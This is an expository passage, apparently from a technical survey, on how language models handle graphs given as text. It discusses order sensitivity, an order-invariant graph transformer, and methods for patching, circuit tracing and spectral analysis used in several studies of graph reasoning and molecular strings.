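In many applications, each node has its own text, such as a web page, and the experimenter has to put these texts in some order. Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, measured the effect of this order with a retrieval task. Every node holds a passage of Wikipedia text with a short record hidden in it. The record gives an access code, the name of the next node, and the name of a decoy. The question comes after all the texts. It names a starting node and asks for the code $k$ steps further on.

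Vajda fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 16,000 such graphs with the nodes in random order. He then took 200 test graphs for each setting and moved the nodes on the correct path together as a block. The block was either in path order or reversed, at one of five places among the other texts. For graphs with 128 nodes, 128 tokens per node and two steps, the accuracies were:

| Path nodes | Start (%) | One quarter in (%) | Middle (%) | Three quarters in (%) | End (%) |
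|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In path order | 94.0 | 88.8 | 80.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Reversed | 87.3 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 37.3 | 40.8 |

The best and worst results differ by 56.7 points, although the graphs, texts and question are the same. Both come from orders deliberately constructed to be extreme, and with all nodes in random order the model scored 74.2%. The model was trained on random orders, but order evidently still affected its answers.

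Order is also only part of the difficulty. With four steps instead of two, no arrangement in any setting scored more than 25%.

### A language model with no node order

Vajda's alternative, the Graph Transformer Language Model (GTLM), starts from the same Llama model but removes every route by which node order could affect the result. Like the graph transformers described earlier, it adds a bias to each attention score. The bias $b(u,v)$ is the same for every pair of tokens from the texts of nodes $u$ and $v$. Three changes make the scores independent of the order of the nodes:

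- Position numbers restart at zero in each node. The model can tell the third word of a text from the tenth, but not the third text from the tenth.
- Tokens in the node texts can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In an ordinary language model, the first node's text could not use information from the second.
- The bias $b(u,v)$ depends only on the graph. The model computes it from shortest-path distances, random-walk probabilities and a version of the Laplacian for directed graphs, in a form that does not depend on the choice of eigenvectors.

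Reordering the nodes then only reorders the rows of the computation. The answer comes from a separate node at the end, which attends to the same set of vectors whatever the order. The edges have no order either, because they enter through $b$ rather than as a list.

In the test with rearranged nodes, GTLM's prediction stayed the same in 11,997 of 12,000 comparisons, and Vajda attributes the three changes to rounding. GTLM scored 100% in all two-step settings and between 94% and 98% with four steps. It also receives the graph's structure directly through the biases, so this advantage does not come from invariance alone.

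The guarantee covers the order of the nodes but not their names. Each node's text contains a name such as "NODE-0728", so renaming the nodes changes the tokens the model reads. An invariant model can still be inaccurate. On a standard set of questions about small graphs, GTLM counted triangles correctly only 31% of the time.

### Missing invariance or extra work

Chu and colleagues take order sensitivity as a sign that language models do not process graphs well, since an ideal model would perform equally well with every edge order. Herbst and colleagues expect some order sensitivity, because a shuffled edge list is a harder input.

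The evidence supports both explanations, for different effects. Extra searching accounts well for the losses on neighbour and shortest-path tasks, since those losses nearly disappear with an adjacency list. It also explains why breadth-first lists help with connectivity. But it does not explain why G1-7B fails to count edges that appear twice, or why its accuracy on the matching task depends on consecutive labels. Both come from training on data in which the labels and format never varied.

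Vajda's results are harder to classify because whether an order creates extra work depends on the architecture. Following two references takes two lookups wherever the records are, so a program that can jump to any record would do the same work for every arrangement. An ordinary language model processes the records from left to right, so the arrangement determines which ones it has already processed when it reaches each record. GTLM does the same computation for every order of the nodes, so no order creates extra work for it.

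An experimenter could separate the effects of labels and order more cleanly than the published tests do. Replacing each number in place, without re-sorting the list, would change only the labels, and shuffling the edges without relabeling them would change only the order. Asking the model to write out a sorted adjacency list before it answers would test whether the loss on shuffled lists comes from searching. If the model copies the graph correctly and the gap between sorted and shuffled lists closes, searching caused the loss. If the gap remains despite a correct copy, the original order still affects the answer in some other way.

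## Tracing circuits in language models that read graphs as text

Accuracy tests show that edge order and labels affect a model's answers, but experimenters need a method such as patching to look for the components that respond to them. The standard tools work unchanged on a written graph because it is a sequence of tokens. The experimenter only has to decide what each token position represents.

Take the road 1–2–3–4 and the question "How many steps is it from 1 to 4?" If every label is a single token, the following lists all have the same length:

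| Change | Edge list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2, 2 3, 3 4 | 3 |
| Edges reordered | 3 4, 1 2, 2 3 | 3 |
| Labels 2 and 3 exchanged | 1 3, 3 2, 2 4 | 3 |
| One endpoint replaced | 1 2, 2 3, 2 4 | 2 |

Pairing the original with the reordered list isolates order, and patching can trace where any change in the output arises.

Pairing it with the relabelled list isolates the names. Each slot still holds the same part of the road, so positions line up. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control for ordinary text, with a donor prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. If a patch from this donor still restores the answer, the patched activation must carry something that does not depend on the tokens. On a graph, a single-slot patch can also disrupt the model's processing, because it may bring in a name that conflicts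 with the other slots, as happened with random node identifiers. An effect therefore shows that names matter in that slot, but not how the model uses them.

Replacing an endpoint changes the graph, as in an ordinary pair of clean and corrupted prompts. However, in a list that gives each edge once, a node's label appears once for each of its neighbours. The replacement above raises the count of label 2 from two to three and lowers the count of label 3 to one, so a component that only counts labels could respond to the change.

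A degree-preserving swap avoids this, and in a list it means exchanging two tokens. Exchanging the 4 in the third edge with the 1 in the last edge turns the six-node cycle "1 2, 2 3, 3 4, 4 5, 5 6, 6 1" into two triangles. Every label still appears twice, but there is no longer a path between nodes 1 and 4.

### Aligning tokens by the edge they state

In the reordered pair, matching by position would copy the state of edge 1–2 onto edge 3–4. Matching tokens by the edge they describe, as a node correspondence matches nodes, would avoid this, but the matched activations are still not interchangeable.

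Most language models have a *causal mask*, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the original list is the donor and the reordered list the recipient, the matched tokens therefore have access to different edges:

| Edge | Edges available in the donor | Edges available in the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–4, 1–2 |
| 2–3 | 1–2, 2–3 | all three |
| 3–4 | all three | 3–4 |

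In the donor run, the state of edge 3–4 can already encode that node 4 is three steps from node 1. In the recipient run, the same edge comes first, so its state cannot contain this information. The patch would supply a result that the recipient normally computes later, so it could have an effect even though the graph is the same and the alignment is correct.

The copied state may also carry its old position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token, so a later head that uses this information to find the next token could attend to the wrong place. Many newer models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. If the experimenter copies the residual stream in these models, the copied content gets the rotation for its new position, but a key copied after rotation keeps the rotation for its old position. Even the residual stream can contain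 position information that the model has computed.

Comparing tokens after the edge list avoids part of the problem, because they have access to all edges in both runs. Reordering only the edges before the one under study also helps. In "1 2, 2 3, 3 4" and "2 3, 1 2, 3 4", edge 3–4 has the same position and the same edges before it, so its state can differ only because of their order. Within an edge, the second endpoint is a better place to patch than the first, because the model hasn't read the whole edge at the first.

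In the pair with a replaced endpoint, the causal mask ensures that all tokens before the replacement have identical states in both runs. Patching them should therefore change nothing, which provides a check on the code. The mask also limits what the experiment can find. If the changed edge comes last, the change cannot affect any other edge's tokens, so the experimenter should repeat the test with that edge in different places.

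Without a causal mask, every token can attend to the whole list, but tokens still have different positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) uses a transformer that reads an adjacency matrix instead of a list, also without a mask, so the input has no edge order. The node numbering remains, because the identity matrix added to the input serves as a position encoding.

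### Search over randomly ordered edges

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed acyclic graphs written as lists of edges. Given a graph, a start node and a goal node, the model had to predict the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They removed the causal mask because the edges came in random order, and they assigned the node labels at random.

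Each token is a pair of *one-hot* vectors (all zeros except for a single 1), one for its label and one for its position. The model receives the two vectors side by side instead of added together, so an experimenter can change either without changing the other. The main model has six layers with one attention head each and reads up to 128 tokens.

Saparov and colleagues then reconstructed a circuit separately for each input:

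1. Run the model and store its activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight of the final token to zero, then to the largest weight in its row. Mark the weight as important if either change lowers the logit of the original prediction enough. Raising weights matters because some tokens attend to everything except the one token whose information they use.
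3. Do the same in earlier layers, also marking weights that affect the important ones in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, find out what it depends on. Replace one node label with an unused one, or set one token's position vector to zero, and check whether the match between query and key changes. The attention weights of earlier layers stay frozen, so the test measures the effect at this layer only.
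5. Starting from the first layer, keep the attention steps whose required labels and positions could have reached the tokens involved. Then discard those with no route to the output.

This procedure doesn't need to align two different lists, because each perturbed input differs from the original in only one label or one position. When comparing graphs, Saparov and colleagues check whether each circuit follows the same algorithm, without matching token positions.

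They propose an algorithm called *path merging*, in which each node's token stores a set of nodes that it can reach, and attention combines these sets. On the directed path 1→2→3→4, node 1 starts with {1, 2}, node 2 with {2, 3} and node 3 with {3, 4}. Merging the first two sets gives node 1 the set {1, 2, 3}, and merging that with node 3's set adds node 4. The sets can double in size with each layer, so the search distance can grow exponentially with depth. The model could also work backwards, storing the nodes that can reach each node.

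The test of path merging used 2,000 inputs, 100 for each search distance. An input counted as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that node's information to the final token. Path merging explained almost all inputs in the trained models that solved the task, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained model.

The test checks for the path-merging algorithm and discards attention steps that do not fit it, so it supports the claim that path merging is present but does not show what else the model does. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may run at the same time. Keeping only the merges and disabling everything else would be a stronger test of whether the merges are enough on their own.

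The merges also sometimes use positions. A head may find the next set by matching labels, or by using position to look for a node one step away. Using position is not necessarily a shortcut, because without it a model reading an edge list could not determine which two labels belong to the same edge.

### Failure on larger graphs

The training data strongly affected whether the models learned to search. Simple random graphs rarely require looking more than two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly on longer searches. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced set with search distances of up to 20 and fewer opportunities for shortcuts, and a model trained on it was nearly perfect. A model trained on distances up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. It often merged smaller sets than were available, which may explain why it could not search as far as its depth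 would allow.

When eight-layer models were trained from 14 random starting points, the share that learned the training task fell to nearly zero as graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau faster but did not clearly need more or less training to solve the task. Letting the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but the model still had difficulty as graphs grew.

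Models with a causal mask and rotary encodings had the same difficulty, but the circuit analysis covers only the models without a mask, so it does not test whether masked models merge paths in the same way. These models are also small and trained from scratch, so their failures do not establish a limit on what large language models can do when they reason at length.

### Edge distances in a shortest-path model

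Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, studied models that do have a causal mask. Their two-layer transformers take an edge list, a node list and a pair of nodes, and output a shortest path in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. During training, they shuffled the edges, the endpoints within each edge and the node list, and relabelled the nodes. The best model reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs.

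A marker token follows each edge in the list, and the model seems to do much of its computation at these markers. In the second layer, one kind of head attends to the markers of edges that contain the current node, and another attends to the markers of edges that contain the target. In the four-head model, the first kind gave relevant edges an average normalized attention of 0.75, compared with 0.029 for other edges. For the second kind, the averages were 0.868 and 0.036. Cohen and colleagues picked these heads by inspecting attention maps.

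Other work on edge lists reports similar results. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) applies circuit tracing, which follows a prediction back through the model's internal features, to path finding and to extracting smaller structures from a graph. *GraphGhost* (2025) finds that, in a toy path task, the model uses earlier context to identify relevant nodes before predicting the next one.

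Cohen and colleagues also compared the marker states after the first layer with the *line graph*. This graph has a node for every original edge and joins two of them if the original edges share an endpoint. For each sample they did the following:

1. Shuffle and relabel the graph 100 times.
2. Collect the marker states each time, matching them by edge.
3. Reduce each set of states to a few principal components, the directions in which the edges differ most.
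4. Compute the distance between every pair of edges and average it over the 100 versions.
5. Compare these averages with the distances between edges in the Laplacian eigenvectors of the line graph.

Over 10,000 samples, the best cosine similarity was 0.928 for the model with one head, 0.907 with two, 0.909 with four and 0.826 with eight. Comparing distances is sensible because flipping an eigenvector's sign does not change them.

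From this they derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. It places the edges at their eigenvector coordinates, finds the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target, and moves along it. The algorithm solves 99.32% of the test set when run without the neural network. The second eigenvector alone was enough for about 80% of graphs. The rest needed more eigenvectors, so some of the accuracy may depend on choosing how many to use for each graph.

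The correlation has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose a marker state records only the edge's two endpoints. For the road 1–2–3–4, write each edge as a row with a 1 for each endpoint:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad XX^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}=2I+A_{\text{line}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{line}}$ is the adjacency matrix of the line graph, and the same identity holds for every graph without repeated edges. Principal components come from this matrix after subtracting the mean row from $X$. In the example, the first component places the three edges in proportion to 1, 0 and −1, which exactly matches the first nonconstant eigenvector of the line graph, though in general the match is only approximate. Even so, a model that stores only the two endpoints, in directions that do not overlap, would produce a geometry related to the line graph's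 spectrum.

The first layer is also limited in its ability to compute anything more global. Every marker starts from the same vector, so its first attention pattern cannot depend on which edge it follows. The marker can copy the two preceding labels, but it cannot selectively attend to other edges that share one of them. Applying the same analysis to the endpoint vectors in $X$ would show how much of the measured similarity needs no spectral computation.

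Two other pieces of evidence are indirect. Cohen and colleagues predicted that the model would need at least as many dimensions as the graph can have edges, which is 45 here. A model with 32 dimensions failed, while those with 64 or more succeeded. The same prediction would hold for any method that needs separate room for each edge. The model and the algorithm also have similar accuracies, but they could still work differently. None of these tests involves patching an activation. A direct test would move a marker state closer to the target edge's state and check whether the predicted path changes accordingly.

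### Patching only the last position

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, avoid aligning edges. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on two graphs, a 4×4 grid with 24 edges and a ring of 16 nodes. Each node is an ordinary noun and each step moves to a neighbouring node, so the text reveals the edges without listing them.

The clean and corrupted walks come from different graphs but end at the same word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues copy the residual stream only at this last position, which has access to the entire walk in both runs. Their metric is the average logit of the word's neighbours in the clean graph minus the average logit of its neighbours in the corrupted graph. Over 200 pairs with walks of 1,400 tokens, the results were:

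| Layer patched | Rescaled patching effect | Held-out contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The last column uses only the final word's neighbours in the clean graph whose edge to that word never appeared in the corrupted walk. A positive value means the patched run favours these neighbours. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the effect is more than a replay of steps in the recipient's context.

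But the edge is held out only from the corrupted walk. The donor walk may contain it many times, since a 1,400-token walk on 24 edges crosses each edge dozens of times on average. During the donor run, the model could look up what followed the current word earlier in the text, and the patch would transfer the result to the corrupted run. Attention heads that do this kind of lookup are called *induction heads*, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues discuss a rival explanation by Arditi based on them. Testing an edge that is missing from both walks would be more informative.

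The score at layer 30 is also weak evidence about graphs, because only one layer follows it, and copying the final position after the last layer would transfer the donor's prediction exactly. The result at layer 16 is more interesting, but the held-out contrast at that layer still strongly favours the corrupted graph.

A second intervention transfers less information. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used 1,000 walks per graph to compute the average difference between final states on the grid and on the ring, then added this single vector to the final position of new ring walks. When multiplied by five, the largest strength used, the vector recovered 0.449 of the difference in the metric. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed after shuffling the graph labels recovered −0.006. This is better evidence for a shared signal that distinguishes the two graphs, because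 the vector was not taken from a matching prompt. However, the vector had a much weaker effect on held-out edges, so it did not give the model a full map of the graph.

They also report that principal components of the node states come to resemble the graph in long contexts. One of their measures does not clearly support this. It should fall as neighbouring nodes move closer together, but it rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens. They favour an account in which induction heads and a representation of the graph work together. Patching one position cannot show where in the text the model would build such a representation.

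### Ring closures in molecular strings

Chemists often write molecules in *SMILES*, a notation that turns a graph of atoms and bonds into a string. Atoms next to each other in the string usually share a bond, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits mark two atoms bonded to each other. For example, "C1CCCC1" is a ring of five carbon atoms, and the two 1s mark the bond that closes the ring.

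In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a six-layer model on about 300 million molecules. They looked for attention heads that match opening and closing symbols, then disabled the heads one at a time and checked how many of the model's generated strings were still valid molecules.

| Disabled head | Attention to the matching symbol (%) | Valid molecules (%) |
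|---|---|---|
| Ring head in layer 2 | 30.7 | 79.6 |
| Ring head in layer 1 | 3.3 | 25.4 |
| Branch head in layer 2 | 49.0 | 63.7 |
| Random heads, average | – | 90.3 |

The head that matters most for validity differs from the one that attends most to the opening digit, so attention maps alone would not have revealed the ring head in layer 1. The layer 1 head also cannot depend on the ring head in layer 2 within the same prediction step, because information only moves to later layers. Varadi and colleagues caution that the model may also close rings in other ways.

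A ring closure is a real bond, but the notation sets it apart from the ring's other bonds. For example, "CC1CCCC1" and "C1CC(C)CC1" both describe the same molecule, a five-carbon ring with one extra carbon attached. In the first string, the digits mark a bond at the atom that carries the extra carbon. In the second, they mark a bond on the opposite side of the ring. A ring head may therefore respond to whichever bond in the ring happens to be written last.

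The same question arises for a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) that predicted with 99.08% accuracy how many more bonds an atom could form. But the number of bonds an atom can still form falls as the string adds bonds to it, so this number describes the part of the molecule written so far. Pushing the activations in the corresponding direction made double and triple bonds more likely.

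Varadi and colleagues also tested the effect of order directly by writing the same molecules in different ways. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that are mostly inactive. In the earliest layer, about 97% of the features active for either version of a molecule were active for both. This overlap fell in deeper layers, and larger autoencoders found more features that depended on order.

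Part of this fall may come from unfamiliar input, because the model saw only one standard string per molecule in training. The causal mask is another reason, because the same atom can follow different parts of the molecule in the two strings. Varadi and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on models trained with randomized strings, which would help separate these two causes.

### A theory of depth, labels and edge order

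Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a single-layer transformer needs a size of at least order $N^2$ to perform depth-first search on every directed graph with $N$ nodes, given as an edge list. Size here means the number of heads times width times numerical precision. With two layers, order $N \log N$ is enough.

The extra layer helps because the two endpoints of an edge are separate tokens. In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies each source label onto the target token next to it, so that one token contains the whole edge. The second layer can then find the edges that leave the current node and read their targets. It sums these tokens' contributions, so edge order cannot make it choose an invalid move. However, the copying is slightly imperfect, and order might still determine which of several valid moves scores highest.

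For $k \geq 3$ layers, they construct a transformer that can check for the target up to

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead. Five layers give a range of 5 steps and six layers a range of 9. As in path merging, each additional layer doubles the distance covered by the stored sets. This construction has no causal mask. With a mask, the token for 1→2 in the list "1 2, 2 3, 3 4" could not collect the later edges, whereas in the reverse order it could. The theorem shows that unmasked models of this kind exist, so it does not establish that masked models have the same range or that trained models use this method.

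Ma and Sojoudi also prove that, when the training loss averages over all relabellings of the nodes, trained weights that initially treat every label alike keep doing so throughout idealized training. But in an experiment that sampled 128 relabellings per step, the weights moved well away from this symmetry before returning close to it. The analysis keeps the first layer fixed and starts from specially chosen weights, so it does not guarantee that an ordinary language model becomes insensitive to the choice of labels.

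### Averaging over edge orders

Of these results, path merging is the strongest evidence of a computation on the graph itself. Saparov and colleagues found it in individual inputs with random labels and edge orders, and changed labels and positions separately to explain each step. In Cohen and colleagues' models, attention to edges at the current and target nodes also follows the graph, since it persists when edges and labels change. The grid-and-ring results are evidence of a signal about which graph produced the walk, but much of that signal could come from copying observed steps. The ring and branch heads in molecular models handle the notation, although the notation they help to write represents real bonds.

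The spectral result is harder to interpret because it depends on averaging. Cohen and colleagues point out that with a causal mask, marker states cannot match the line graph perfectly in a single run, since later edges may bring two earlier edges closer together. They average over edge orders to reduce this problem, so the average distances can reflect the whole graph even if no single run contains them. For instance, in any order that starts with edge 1–2, the state of that edge is the same whatever edges follow. The model has to find its path from the states in one run, without the average.

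Averaging patching effects is safer than averaging states, because each effect comes from an actual run of the model. Averaging effects also shows whether a result holds when the edges are listed in a different order. On the three-edge road, the experimenter can test all $3! \times 2^3 = 48$ lists, counting both ways of writing each edge. Larger graphs require a random sample of lists.

An average can still hide how the model works. Suppose that patching edge 3–4 has an effect of 1 when the edge comes last, because its state then contains the result of the search, and no effect otherwise. The edge comes last in a third of the orders, so the average is $\tfrac13$, the same as if the effect were $\tfrac13$ in every order. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* raises the same concern about circuit searches that return one circuit per data set, because they cannot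 reveal several mechanisms within one task. The experimenter should also group the effects by the edge's position and by which neighbouring edges come before it.

Relabelling has to be tested separately, because a component that relies on consecutive labels could pass a test over every ordering of the list. If a model was trained only on sorted lists, averaging its results over shuffled lists would mix dependence on order with the effect of unfamiliar input. The comparison is easier to interpret with a model trained on random orders, like those of Saparov and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues.
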